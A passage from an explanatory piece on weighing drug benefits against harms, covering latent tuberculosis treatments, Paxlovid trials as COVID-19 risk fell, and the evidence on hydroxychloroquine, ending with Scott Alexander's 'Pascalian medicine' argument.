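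Other facts about a patient can outweigh the test result. *A Quantitative Benefit-Risk Analysis of Isoniazid for Treatment of Latent Tuberculosis Infection* divided Canadian contacts of tuberculosis patients into 32 groups by age, birthplace, vaccination, closeness of contact and skin test result. Its results were against isoniazid for vaccinated people with only casual contact, even if they tested positive, and in favour of it for foreign-born close contacts under 35, even if they tested negative. The results differed from existing guidelines for only 3.9% of contacts.

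Doctors now often use a blood test instead of the skin test, but Tabackman and colleagues point out that both are poor at predicting which carriers will fall ill.

### Rifampin and pyrazinamide

Patients would be more likely to finish a shorter treatment, and in 2000 the CDC and the American Thoracic Society recommended a two-month combination of two other tuberculosis drugs, rifampin and pyrazinamide. The main evidence was a trial of 1,583 people with HIV in four countries. Each year, tuberculosis developed in 0.8% of patients given the combination and 1.1% of those given isoniazid for 12 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eighty percent completed the shorter treatment, compared with 69% for isoniazid. Abnormal liver tests were more common with isoniazid.

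But the recommendation also covered people without HIV, for whom there was much less evidence, some of it worrying. In a pilot study of 402 HIV-negative adults in North America, 17 of those on the combination had clearly raised liver enzymes, compared with five on isoniazid and one on rifampin alone. Fifteen stopped the combination because of side effects, two stopped isoniazid and none stopped rifampin. A smaller study of adults in Poland had similar results. The 2000 guideline reported these results and noted that the rates were higher than in the studies of people with HIV, but still recommended the combination.

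By August 2001, CDC had investigated 21 patients who went to hospital with severe liver injury after taking the combination, according to *Background*, a CDC press notice. Five of them died. The reports do not include the number of people who took the drugs, so they cannot be used to calculate a death rate. CDC and the American Thoracic Society nevertheless revised their advice within 16 months of first publishing it. They made nine months of isoniazid the standard treatment for people without HIV and reserved the combination, with closer monitoring, for people at high risk who were unlikely to finish isoniazid. CDC no longer recommends the combination.

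The available data still did not suggest an excessive risk in people with HIV, so the original trial's findings may have been correct for its participants. They also had much more to gain, because their risk of tuberculosis was so high. HIV-negative carriers had less to gain, and they faced dangers from the treatment that the main trial had not revealed.

### Shorter treatments and current advice

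Rifampin without pyrazinamide has done much better. CDC now prefers three treatments: weekly isoniazid with rifapentine (a longer-acting relative of rifampin) for three months, daily isoniazid with rifampin for three months, or daily rifampin alone for four months. It lists isoniazid alone for six or nine months as the alternative. The World Health Organization still strongly recommends isoniazid alone, alongside the two three-month combinations, but notes that it is becoming less preferable as shorter treatments become more widely available.

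In trials that WHO reviewed, a weekly combination of isoniazid and rifapentine caused 84% less liver damage than isoniazid alone in adults without HIV, and 74% less in adults with it. Four months of rifampin prevented tuberculosis about as well as nine months of isoniazid. The share of adults who completed treatment was 15 percentage points higher with rifampin, and the share who had a serious adverse event was 1.1 points lower.

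If a treatment as effective as isoniazid causes 84% less hepatitis, its break-even risk is also 84% lower. In the earlier comparison, people infected 25 years ago would reach that risk in about six years instead of 35. A safer drug can therefore be worth taking for people who should have refused isoniazid.

The new treatments have other drawbacks. Rifampin and rifapentine interfere with many medicines, including some HIV drugs, blood thinners and hormonal contraceptives. Between 4% and 19% of people on the weekly combination get a flu-like reaction, according to Sterling. In the model of household contacts in *Integrating Early Tuberculosis States Into Contact Management in Peru*, the weekly combination had the highest rate of serious side effects and rifampin alone had the lowest. Rifampin may be the better choice for older people, although the model's results depend on the rates put into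 it.

Three recent trials tested whether one month of daily isoniazid and rifapentine could replace the three-month version. *Acceptability and safety of one versus three months of rifapentine and isoniazid* reports that in Brazil, completion was somewhat higher with the one-month version (89.6% against 84.1%), but more patients had a significant side effect or stopped because of one (16.1% against 10.4%). In South Africa and India, completion was lower in the one-month group (75.6% against 87.6%) when researchers also measured it with devices that recorded each opening of the medicine container. A Thai trial in 1,500 people with HIV found two cases of tuberculosis in the one-month group and one in the three-month group. So few people fell ill that the trials provide little evidence about which version prevents more tuberculosis.

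There is also little evidence on safety in some of the people who need treatment most. IDSA Reporter's *Review finds gaps in TB safety evidence* (2026) describes a review of 27 studies of people taking or about to start immune-suppressing drugs. About 5.3% stopped isoniazid because of side effects, and 2% stopped isoniazid combined with rifampin or rifapentine. But only isoniazid had been studied in patients already taking immune-suppressing drugs, and most of the studies had serious weaknesses.

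People who caught the infection long ago are at the other end of the range. US guidance recommends testing immigrants from countries where tuberculosis is common, regardless of their age or how long they have lived in the US. Tabackman and colleagues modelled what would happen over 30 years to 10,000 such immigrants with positive blood tests, excluding those with HIV, diabetes or other conditions that raise the risk. The last two columns of the table follow from their results.

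| Age and time since arrival | Tuberculosis cases per 10,000, no treatment | With four months of rifampin | Cases prevented | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, just arrived | 689 | 119 | 569 | 18 |
| 65, just arrived | 502 | 82 | 420 | 24 |
| 35, arrived 25 years ago | 44 | 11 | 33 | 305 |
| 65, arrived 25 years ago | 11 | 3 | 9 | 1,131 |

The risk depends enormously on how long ago someone immigrated but, among new arrivals, little on age. The model assumes that people were infected just before they immigrated and were never exposed to tuberculosis again, so it will underestimate the risk for someone who often visits relatives in a country where the disease is common.

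For the 65-year-olds who arrived long ago, no treatment was the best choice in 94.7% of simulations, mostly because of the cost. Rifampin still saved each of them about half a day of healthy life, but at $193,600 per healthy year, which was above the researchers' limit of $50,000.

Isoniazid could well do this group more harm than good. In the model, it prevents about five deaths from tuberculosis per 100,000 of these older immigrants over 30 years. The older estimate from the Food and Drug Administration's reports was 23 deaths from hepatitis per 100,000 people treated. Even if monitoring prevented three quarters of those deaths, isoniazid would kill about as many of these immigrants as it saved.

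## Paxlovid as COVID-19 became less dangerous

A tuberculosis carrier's risk depends on when they caught the infection, so doctors see patients at every level of risk in the same year. But the risk from COVID-19 fell for nearly everyone at about the same time, as vaccines and earlier infections built up immunity and the milder Omicron variants replaced Delta. Researchers tested Paxlovid, the best-known COVID-19 antiviral, on unvaccinated people in 2021, and within a year or two doctors were prescribing it to people who were far less likely to become seriously ill.

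Paxlovid is Pfizer's brand name for nirmatrelvir-ritonavir. Patients take it for five days, starting within five days of their first symptoms. Nirmatrelvir blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. Ritonavir slows the breakdown of nirmatrelvir in the body but does nothing against this virus itself.

### The first trial, in unvaccinated people

In 2021 Pfizer ran a trial called EPIC-HR in 2,246 adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine and had at least one risk factor for severe disease, such as obesity, smoking or high blood pressure. Most had the Delta variant. The researchers randomly gave them Paxlovid or a placebo and counted how many in each group went to hospital because of COVID-19, or died of any cause, within 28 days.

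*Oral antiviral treatments for COVID-19* gives the counts as 66 of 1,046 people on placebo (6.3%) and 8 of 1,039 on Paxlovid (0.8%), which works out to a relative risk reduction of 88%. Thirteen people on placebo died and nobody on Paxlovid did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) analysed a slightly different set of participants and put the absolute risk reduction at 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.3) and the relative reduction at 86% (72% to 93%). The number needed to treat was about 18.

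This is a very large effect for a pill. But about 94% of the people on placebo neither went to hospital nor died, even though Pfizer had chosen unvaccinated people at high risk. The FDA authorised the drug for emergency use in December 2021.

### A second trial with few severe cases

Between August 2021 and July 2022, Pfizer's second trial, EPIC-SR (standard risk), recruited fully vaccinated people with a risk factor, and people with no risk factor who had never been vaccinated or had not had a vaccine in the past year. According to *Nirmatrelvir-Ritonavir and COVID-19 Mortality and Hospitalization Among Patients With Vulnerability to COVID-19*, Pfizer announced in June 2022 that it was closing the trial because so few participants were going to hospital or dying.

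The full results came out two years later in *Nirmatrelvir for Vaccinated or Unvaccinated Adult Outpatients with Covid-19* (2024). Ten of 634 people on placebo (1.6%) went to hospital for COVID-19 or died, compared with 5 of 654 on Paxlovid (0.8%). The risk was 0.8 percentage points lower with Paxlovid, with a confidence interval from 2.0 points lower to 0.4 points higher. Paxlovid may have halved the risk, but a difference of five people could easily be due to chance. Symptoms lasted a median of 12 days with Paxlovid and 13 with placebo, a difference that could also be due to chance.

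### The British and Canadian trials

Two publicly funded trials then tested Paxlovid in people, most of whom had received several vaccine doses. PANORAMIC, in the United Kingdom, recruited for its Paxlovid comparison from April 2022 to March 2024, and CanTreatCOVID, in Canada, recruited from January 2023 to September 2024. Butler, Pinto and colleagues (2026) reported both trials in *Oral nirmatrelvir-ritonavir for COVID-19 in higher risk outpatients*.

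The 4,232 participants were either aged 50 or over, or younger adults with another illness that raised their risk. Their average age was about 55, and 98% had received at least two vaccine doses. The researchers randomly assigned them to Paxlovid plus usual care or to usual care alone. There was no placebo, so participants knew whether they were taking the drug. The main outcome was unplanned hospital admission or death, from any cause, within 28 days.

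The last column of the table shows what the number needed to treat would be if Paxlovid had cut the risk by 88% in every trial, as it did in the first.

| Trial | Hospital or death without Paxlovid | With Paxlovid | Number needed to treat at an 88% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-HR | 66 of 1,046 (6.3%) | 8 of 1,039 (0.8%) | 18 |
| EPIC-SR | 10 of 634 (1.6%) | 5 of 654 (0.8%) | 72 |
| CanTreatCOVID | 4 of 324 (1.2%) | 2 of 343 (0.6%) | 92 |
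| PANORAMIC | 11 of 1,673 (0.7%) | 14 of 1,698 (0.8%) | 173 |

In PANORAMIC, the odds of the outcome were 1.18 times as high with Paxlovid as without, after adjustment for age, vaccination and other illnesses. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, was 0.55 to 2.62. In CanTreatCOVID, the odds ratio was 0.48 (0.08 to 2.23). Neither result shows a benefit or rules one out. Nobody died in either trial.

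Across the two trials, 15 of 1,997 people on usual care went to hospital, a baseline risk of 0.75%. About 99.2% therefore avoided both hospital and death without the drug. The medical news site AusDoc cited this figure in *COVID-19 antiviral fails to reduce deaths or hospitalisations in high-risk vaccinated patients* and reported that the Australian government had spent an estimated A$840 million on Paxlovid between 2022 and 2025.

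### A smaller risk or a weaker effect

Paxlovid prevented so much less in 2022–24 than in 2021 for one or both of two possible reasons. Far fewer patients may have been headed for a bad outcome, so that preventing the same fraction helped fewer of them, or the drug may have prevented a smaller fraction.

The fall in baseline risk explains most of the drop in Paxlovid's absolute benefit. An 88% reduction in risk would prevent about 555 admissions or deaths per 10,000 people at the baseline risk in EPIC-HR, but only 66 at the baseline risk in the two later trials. The number needed to treat would rise from 18 to about 151. A weaker relative effect could remove at most the remaining 66. The participants in these trials also differed in age, country and other illnesses, so the fall in baseline risk does not measure how much any one person's risk fell.

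Paxlovid's relative effect also appears to have been smaller in the two later trials. At the usual-care rates, the 2,041 people who took it would have had about 15 admissions or deaths without it. An 88% reduction would have left about 2, but there were 16. A simple pooling of the trials gives a 95% confidence interval from a 48% reduction in risk to slightly more than a doubling. This excludes an 88% reduction, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 2 and 16.

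But EPIC-HR counted only admissions for COVID-19, whereas the British and Canadian researchers counted every unplanned admission, including those an antiviral can't prevent, such as for a broken hip. This would have made little difference in 2021, when COVID-19 put one participant in 16 in hospital, but it could make a large difference at a baseline risk of 0.75%. Suppose that 5% of people like these have an emergency admission in an ordinary year. About 0.4% would then have one in any 28 days, which is about half of all the admissions seen with usual care. Paxlovid could prevent only the other half, so if its effect were unchanged, about 9 events would be expected instead of 2. Chance could just about explain 16 events if 9 were expected.

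The other evidence on the relative effect is mixed:

- In EPIC-SR, which counted only admissions for COVID-19, the reduction was about 50%. An 88% reduction would have left one or two events on Paxlovid, and there were five.
- Leister-Tebbe, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir Versus Placebo in Unvaccinated and Vaccinated High Risk Patients*, split Pfizer's trials by immunity. The reduction was 87.9% among EPIC-HR participants who already had antibodies, but 57.6% among vaccinated participants in EPIC-SR.
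- McLaughlin, Leister-Tebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of nirmatrelvir-ritonavir in high-risk trial participants*, pooled these two groups, 1,600 people in all. They found a reduction of 73.7% (21.4% to 91.3%) and a number needed to treat of 71.

The pooled analysis is the best argument that Paxlovid still works well in people with some immunity. Pfizer employees did the analysis, which is a reason for some caution, but a bigger problem is that it rests on about 15 events with placebo and 4 with Paxlovid. Three fifths of the participants were unvaccinated, previously infected people from 2021, who may not resemble people who have had several vaccine doses and an Omicron infection.

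Studies of ordinary patients are much larger but harder to interpret. *Nirmatrelvir plus ritonavir for early COVID-19 and hospitalization* followed 30,322 mostly vaccinated Americans aged 50 and over in early 2022. Of those with a prescription for Paxlovid, 0.66% went to hospital, compared with 0.96% of those without. The people with prescriptions were older and had more illnesses, which would hide some of the benefit. But patients who went to hospital within a day or two of their diagnosis had little time to get a prescription, and counting them as untreated makes the drug look better than it is. Researchers can adjust for such problems, but probably not completely.

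Paxlovid has probably lost some of its relative effect, though nobody knows how much. A relative risk reduction of 20% to 50% would be consistent with both Pfizer's pooled analysis and the British and Canadian results. At a baseline risk of 0.75%, the number needed to treat would be roughly 270 to 670.

Pfizer and NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should pay for, argued over this question before the 2026 results. Pfizer said that a change in patients' risk does not change how a drug works. NICE's *Nirmatrelvir plus ritonavir and tocilizumab for treating COVID-19* (2023) reports that its committee accepted this but still expected the relative effect to shrink as immunity, the virus and hospital care changed. The committee therefore relied on EPIC-SR rather than EPIC-HR for people over 70 and people with diabetes, obesity or heart failure, even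 though EPIC-SR had few events. The later trials suggest that the committee was right to be wary.

### Faster recovery and less virus

Paxlovid still acts against the virus, which no one has shown for hydroxychloroquine. Butler and colleagues measured the virus in several hundred PANORAMIC participants. On day 5, at the end of treatment, those on Paxlovid had 87% less virus than those on usual care, and 29% had no detectable virus, compared with 17% on usual care. By day 14 there was little difference between the groups.

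People taking Paxlovid also said they recovered sooner. In PANORAMIC, 33% had recovered by day 14 and stayed well until day 28, compared with 22% on usual care. The median time to recovery was 14 days instead of 21. In CanTreatCOVID, 69% had an early and lasting recovery, compared with 53%, and the median time was 6 days instead of 9. If these differences are real, about one in nine British participants who took Paxlovid, and one in six Canadian ones, recovered early because of it. Someone with a 0.75% risk of hospital admission might reasonably take Paxlovid just to recover sooner.

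Recovery is subjective, and these participants knew what they were taking, so those given an expensive new antiviral may have felt better or been readier to call themselves recovered. Butler and colleagues point to the fall in virus as a reason to believe the result. They also mention an earlier British trial without a placebo in which two antibiotics had no meaningful effect, so knowing about the treatment does not always produce a benefit.

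The placebo-controlled trials suggest a smaller gain. Symptoms ended two days sooner with Paxlovid in EPIC-HR and one day sooner in EPIC-SR, though the EPIC-SR difference could be due to chance. The trials defined recovery differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. Promising a patient a gain of a day or two seems safer than promising a week.

### Interactions with other medicines

Most side effects of Paxlovid are minor. The most common are an unpleasant taste and diarrhoea. In PANORAMIC, 128 of the 1,743 people assigned to the drug stopped taking it because of side effects, mostly the taste or nausea. In CanTreatCOVID, 12 people on usual care had a serious adverse event, compared with 4 on Paxlovid.

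The serious danger comes from ritonavir, which keeps nirmatrelvir in the body by blocking an enzyme. That enzyme also breaks down many other medicines, so they can build up to toxic levels. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the official US label, opens with a boxed warning about severe and sometimes fatal interactions. Patients must not combine Paxlovid with certain drugs for heart rhythm, migraine or psychosis, among others. They can stop some medicines, such as the cholesterol drug simvastatin, for a few days. Other drugs make the body clear Paxlovid too fast, including rifampin and rifapentine, the newer treatments for latent tuberculosis. Stopping them just before starting Paxlovid does not help, because their effect lingers.

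The trials provide almost no evidence of how often these interactions injure people, because they excluded anyone taking a medicine with a dangerous interaction. The harm rate in practice depends on how carefully doctors and pharmacists check for them. Suppose that Paxlovid seriously injures 1 in 1,000 patients through interactions, and that such an injury is as bad as a hospital admission for COVID-19. If the drug prevents 88% of admissions, the break-even risk is 0.11%, far below the baseline risk in any of the trials. If it prevents only 20%, the break-even risk rises to 0.5%, and the baseline risk has been falling towards that level, with 0.75% recorded in the British and Canadian trials.

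Some of the people who could benefit most from Paxlovid are also the most likely to be harmed by it. Transplant patients remain at high risk from COVID-19 because they take drugs that suppress the immune system. Two of these drugs, tacrolimus and cyclosporine, are among the medicines that doctors most often report in serious interactions with Paxlovid. For these patients, the risk of harm from Paxlovid rises along with the benefit, rather than staying fixed as is usually assumed. Doctors can often lower the danger by adjusting the dose and testing the blood.

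### What the 2026 trials leave open

The lack of a placebo matters much less for hospital admissions than for recovery, since knowing whether they got the drug rarely affects whether people are admitted. The small number of events, only 31 in the two trials together, is a bigger weakness. PANORAMIC was originally meant to have 5,300 people in each group. The target was lowered to 1,438 in 2023, based on the assumptions that 1.3% of people on usual care would go to hospital or die and that Paxlovid would prevent about three quarters of these cases. The rate on usual care turned out to be half the assumed 1.3%. The trial was therefore likely to detect an effect close to the one in EPIC-HR, but could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter or a third.

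Participants began treatment a median of four days after their first symptoms in PANORAMIC and three days after in CanTreatCOVID. An antiviral may work better if patients start it sooner, but many patients in ordinary practice don't.

The trials also included few people with severely weakened immune systems. In Britain, such people could already get antivirals from the National Health Service, so they had little reason to join a trial in which they might get none. The results are therefore a poor guide for someone who has had a kidney transplant, though they are a good one for a vaccinated 55-year-old with asthma.

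### Molnupiravir

PANORAMIC had already tested another antiviral, molnupiravir, on a much larger scale. *Platform adaptive trial of novel antivirals for early treatment of COVID-19* reports that the drug's company-sponsored trial, in 1,433 outpatients, had found an absolute risk reduction of 3.0 percentage points (0.1 to 5.9). The British government bought large quantities of molnupiravir, and people disagreed about whether to give it to patients at once or test it first in a mostly vaccinated population.

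The government chose to run a trial, PANORAMIC. *Democratising the design and delivery of large-scale randomised, controlled clinical trials* describes how the molnupiravir part of the trial enrolled 26,411 people between December 2021 and April 2022. Molnupiravir did not reduce hospital admissions and deaths, which occurred in about 0.8% of people with or without it. Because the trial had so many participants, this is stronger evidence than the Paxlovid result. An absolute reduction of 3 percentage points was no longer possible, because the baseline risk was below 1%.

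Molnupiravir could cause an unusual harm, mostly to people who never took it. The drug gets into the virus's genetic material and causes copying errors, which build up until the virus can no longer reproduce. If treatment fails to clear the infection, some of the mutated virus could survive and spread to other people. Most of the mutations would weaken the virus or do nothing, but one might help it. The chance of this is presumably tiny for each patient, but it adds up over everyone treated. An ordinary trial would not detect this harm because it compares the health of its own participants.

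The concern is greatest for patients with weak immune systems, in whom the virus can persist for a long time. Clinical experts told NICE that new variants can develop during such infections, and that a treatment that fails to clear the virus may make this more likely. Yet these patients are also the most likely to benefit. Molnupiravir is easier to justify for a few thousand of them who cannot take Paxlovid than for millions of people who would recover anyway.

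### Who should take these drugs now

NICE first recommended Paxlovid for people at the highest risk, including those whose illness or medication weakens their response to vaccines. In March 2024 it added everyone aged 70 or over and people with diabetes, obesity or heart failure. It removed these added groups in May 2025, according to NICE's *Update information*, after Pfizer replaced a confidential discount with a list price of £829 per course. NICE still recommends the drug for the highest-risk group.

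The reason was the drug's cost, not its toxicity. NICE estimated that 2.4% to 2.8% of untreated people in the highest-risk group would go to hospital. If Paxlovid prevented 88% of these admissions, the drug would cost £33,000 to £39,000 for each admission prevented. At the 0.75% risk in the British and Canadian trials, that figure would rise to about £125,000, or about £220,000 if Paxlovid prevented only 50% of admissions. A healthy-looking 72-year-old who takes no interacting medicines might still gain a little from Paxlovid, but the health service could do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

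Risk varies widely even within the highest-risk group. In one study that NICE considered, 15.9% of people with immune deficiencies went to hospital. At that risk, an 88% reduction would mean a number needed to treat of 7, lower than in the original trial.

NICE's *Molnupiravir for treating COVID-19* recommends molnupiravir for people with the same risk factors because it is cost-effective in people with weakened immune systems. American advice in 2023 was to use it only when patients could not get or take either Paxlovid or remdesivir, an antiviral given by drip.

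Paxlovid's US label of February 2025 covers treatment of any adult with mild or moderate COVID-19 who is at high risk of severe disease, whether vaccinated or not. It does not cover preventing infection after contact with a patient, a use Pfizer tested without success. The label leaves doctors to judge who is at high risk, and many of the people who qualify resemble the participants in PANORAMIC.

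For the patients whom NICE still covers, the main evidence for Paxlovid comes from EPIC-HR, a trial in unvaccinated people. NICE's committee reasoned that people who respond poorly to vaccines are in much the same position as those participants. This is plausible, but Pfizer's treatment trials included very few people with weakened immune systems, so doctors are treating the patients most likely to need the drug based on results from people who were mostly unlike them.

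## Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin against COVID-19: drugs that might not work

Paxlovid had passed a large trial before doctors prescribed it widely. In the spring of 2020, no drug had yet passed such a trial against COVID-19, and doctors in many countries gave patients hydroxychloroquine, an old treatment for malaria and arthritis, without knowing whether it worked against the virus. Ivermectin, a treatment for parasitic worms, later became popular on similarly weak evidence.

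### Allowing for the chance that a drug is useless

Without good trials, the calculation needs one more factor, the probability that the drug works at all:

expected net benefit = probability that it works × baseline risk × relative risk reduction if it works − harm rate × harm weight

Suppose an infected person has a 0.5% risk of dying, and there is a 10% chance that a drug lowers this risk by 20%. The expected benefit is 10% × 0.5% × 20% = 0.01%, or one death prevented per 10,000 people treated. This is the average of a 90% chance that the drug prevents no deaths and a 10% chance that it prevents ten.

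The chance that the drug works affects only the expected benefit, because the drug is equally toxic whether or not it works. If this drug kills more than one in 10,000 of the people who take it, for example by disturbing the heart's rhythm, it does more harm than good on average.

| Risk of death without the drug | Deaths averted per 10,000 if the chance of working is 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
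| 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 50 | 250 |

The formula slightly overstates the drug's expected benefit, because it leaves out the chance that the drug makes the disease worse. In the example, a 10% chance that the drug raises the death rate by a tenth would cancel half of the expected benefit.

### The "nothing to lose" argument

In March 2020 President Trump tweeted that hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin, an antibiotic, could together be "one of the biggest game changers in the history of medicine". He was referring to a French study of 42 people. According to the science writer Chivers (2020), the researchers did not assign the treatment at random, and their results left out one patient who died and three who went into intensive care.

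About one in 200 people infected with COVID-19 was dying, so a drug given to everyone could easily kill some who would have recovered. Many people still thought that weak evidence was enough in an emergency. Chivers compared their argument to jumping from a burning building with a bedsheet as a parachute, which makes sense if the alternative is certain death. He replied that most people with COVID-19 were not facing certain death.

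The argument for giving such a drug is much stronger for patients already in hospital. About a quarter of them were dying in Britain, so a drug with a 10% chance of reducing deaths by 20% would avert an expected 50 deaths per 10,000 patients. Doctors could reasonably accept a fairly toxic drug for that benefit, but it could also seriously harm the three quarters of patients who would have survived without it.

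### The American authorisation and its withdrawal

The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine for emergency use on 28 March 2020, but only for hospital patients who could not join a trial. It chose this group partly because they had more to gain than people with mild illness and doctors could watch them for side effects. There was little evidence that the drugs worked in patients. Both acted against the virus in the laboratory, a brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement, and the French researchers had found less virus in 20 treated patients.

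By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine. Doctors were supposed to report what happened to their patients, but the government had received results for only 1,763 people, according to FDA (2020). Of these, 68% had left hospital and 32% had died. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether the drug had saved or killed any of them.

The agency withdrew the authorisation on 15 June. Its reviewers had recalculated how much of the drug reaches the lungs and concluded that the suggested doses were unlikely to affect the virus and that much larger doses would be too toxic. A randomised trial of 150 patients had also failed to confirm that the drug clears the virus faster. The most persuasive new evidence was a preliminary result from RECOVERY, a British trial.

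### What the hospital trials found

The RECOVERY trial tested several treatments at once in 176 British hospitals. In it, Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the patients on hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 25.0% of those on usual care. The death rate was 1.09 times as high with the drug (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). In these patients, the drug could therefore have prevented at most about 3% of deaths, not the 20% in the example. Patients on hydroxychloroquine also stayed in hospital longer, a median of 16 days compared with 13.

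Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, combined 26 trials of hydroxychloroquine with 10,012 patients, including unpublished trials whose investigators supplied their data. The odds of death were 1.11 times as high with the drug as without it (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.20). In a hospital where a quarter of patients would die without the drug, this would mean about 200 extra deaths per 10,000 patients treated, or fewer than 40 at the lower end of the interval.

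Adding up the deaths in these trials gives the opposite impression. Of the patients on hydroxychloroquine, 14.0% died, compared with 16.9% of the others. RECOVERY's patients, who were very ill, raised the comparison group's average death rate because twice as many of them received usual care as received the drug. Axfors and colleagues avoided this error by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results.

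It is uncertain whether hydroxychloroquine killed hospital patients, though much clearer that it did not save them. According to a commentary published by the American College of Emergency Physicians, the drug probably did kill patients, and doctors should assume a new treatment is harmful until there is reasonable evidence of benefit. But most of the evidence comes from RECOVERY and a similar World Health Organization trial, Solidarity, which both used relatively high doses. In the lower-dose trials, the odds ratio for death was 0.97 (0.73 to 1.30), which is compatible with either benefit or harm.

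Axfors and colleagues found only three deaths across five outpatient trials, so their result can't show whether early treatment helps people with mild illness.

### How often the drug disturbs the heart

Hydroxychloroquine lengthens the QT interval, which is roughly the time the heart muscle takes to recover electrically after each beat. This can occasionally set off torsades de pointes, a heart rhythm that can kill. By May 2020 the FDA had received 109 reports of serious heart problems in COVID-19 patients on hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, 25 of them fatal. The agency could not calculate a rate because it did not know how many people had taken the drugs, and COVID-19 itself can damage the heart.

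Trials suggest that the danger from hydroxychloroquine alone is small. In RECOVERY, 0.7% of patients on the drug and 0.4% of those not given it developed one of two serious rhythm disturbances, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One patient had torsades de pointes and recovered. Garcia, Tsang and colleagues (2023), in *Hydroxychloroquine-Chloroquine, QT-Prolongation, and Major Adverse Cardiac Events*, found no reported case of torsades among 7,404 participants in 41 other trials. However, 28 of these trials had no plan to look for major heart events, and those with one were much more likely to report some.

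If about half of the 7,404 people in these trials took the drug and no cases occurred, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 8 per 10,000, while the expected benefit in the example is one death averted. Not every case is fatal, but the trials cannot show that the harm is smaller than the benefit.

*Risk of hydroxychloroquine alone and in combination with azithromycin* analysed more than 950,000 people who took hydroxychloroquine for rheumatoid arthritis. In the first 30 days, serious problems were no more common among them than among people on another arthritis drug. When they also took azithromycin, their risk of dying from heart disease or stroke was about twice as high as with a different antibiotic (2.19 times, 1.22 to 3.94). Trump had recommended this combination. Of the FDA's 109 reports of heart problems, 75 mentioned azithromycin.

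The dose also matters, because an old drug's good safety record applies to the doses and patients in which doctors have used it. *Pharmacometric and Electrocardiographic Evaluation of Chloroquine and Azithromycin in Healthy Volunteers* describes a Brazilian trial that stopped early after 16 of 41 patients on an unusually high dose of chloroquine died, compared with 6 of 40 on a lower dose.

### Retracted estimates of the harm

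On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 hospital patients, almost 15,000 of whom had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine. It reported that those who took either drug were about 30% more likely to die. Four days later, having just explained how bad studies mislead people, Chivers recommended it as a much better one. *COVID-19 prevention and treatment* describes the data as "almost certainly fabricated", and the study was withdrawn within two weeks.

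By then, British and French regulators had halted trials of hydroxychloroquine, and the World Health Organization had suspended its own. RECOVERY continued only because its monitoring committee urgently examined the unpublished results and saw no reason to stop. PRINCIPLE, a British trial in outpatients, had enrolled 413 of a planned 3,000 people and never resumed testing the drug.

In 2024, *Deaths induced by compassionate use of hydroxychloroquine during the first COVID-19 wave* gave a second estimate of about 17,000 deaths in six countries, based on applying the 11% increase from Axfors and colleagues to estimates of how many hospital patients took the drug. The journal retracted the paper later that year, partly because some of the data were unreliable. Even with perfect records of who took the drug, the confidence interval around the 11% would allow a toll anywhere from one fifth as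 large to nearly twice as large. People still quote both the 30% and the 17,000, but neither is fit to use as a harm rate.

### Prevention and mild illness

The best evidence in favour of hydroxychloroquine comes from healthy people who took it before they were infected. Schilling, Mukaka and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for the prevention of COVID-19 (COPCOV)*, gave 4,652 unvaccinated adults (median age 29) in 11 countries hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine or a placebo for three months. COVID-19 with symptoms developed in 10.3% of those on the drugs and 12.2% of those on placebo, a relative risk of 0.85 (0.72 to 1.00). When the researchers added 11 earlier trials, the relative risk was 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91).

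If the result is right, about 55 people had to take the drug for three months to prevent one mild illness. The drug did not make the illness milder in people who caught COVID-19, and nobody in either group died. No serious side effect was attributable to the drugs, but with 2,320 people taking them, the true rate could still be as high as 13 per 10,000.

The evidence is less certain than the pooled figure suggests. Swab tests showed a large difference, with 24 confirmed illnesses on the drugs and 56 on placebo. Blood tests for antibodies, which identified most of the cases, showed only a small difference. Blood results were missing for 24% of participants. Schilling and colleagues had planned to enrol 40,000 people and blame the shortfall partly on the false reports of heart damage.

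The COPCOV and RECOVERY results are compatible, because a drug can slightly lower the chance of a mild infection in a healthy 29-year-old and do nothing for a 65-year-old on oxygen. "The probability that it works" therefore has no meaning unless the patients and the outcome are specified. A moderate chance of preventing a week of coughing should not be entered in the formula as a chance of preventing death.

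In *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, Hobbs, Dorward and colleagues (2025) found that 7 of 190 outpatients on the drug and 6 of 194 on usual care went to hospital, too few to show whether the drug affected admissions. But the patients on hydroxychloroquine reported recovering two days sooner. Only 24 participants had tested positive for the virus, so most of those who felt better may never have had COVID-19. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the drug reduces inflammation in respiratory illness generally. The lack of a placebo is a simpler explanation, and the British and Canadian trials of Paxlovid had the same problem.

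### Pascalian medicine

In *Pascalian Medicine* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether people should take cheap, safe drugs that probably don't work. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists justifies belief because the reward is so great. Alexander saw about a 10% chance that ivermectin worked against COVID-19 and a 25% chance that vitamin D did. If either worked, it might save someone's life for about $20 and some inconvenience.

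Alexander's example was curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, for which nine studies had reported very good results. If there is a 5% chance that it cuts deaths by 70%, giving it to 10,000 people with a 0.5% risk of death would prevent 1.75 deaths on average. At $10 per person, this costs about $57,000 per death prevented, far less than rich countries routinely pay to save a life. Someone who took twenty such substances, each with an independent 5% chance of working, would have a 64% chance that at least one worked. On these numbers, refusing them all because none has been proven to work looks like a mistake.

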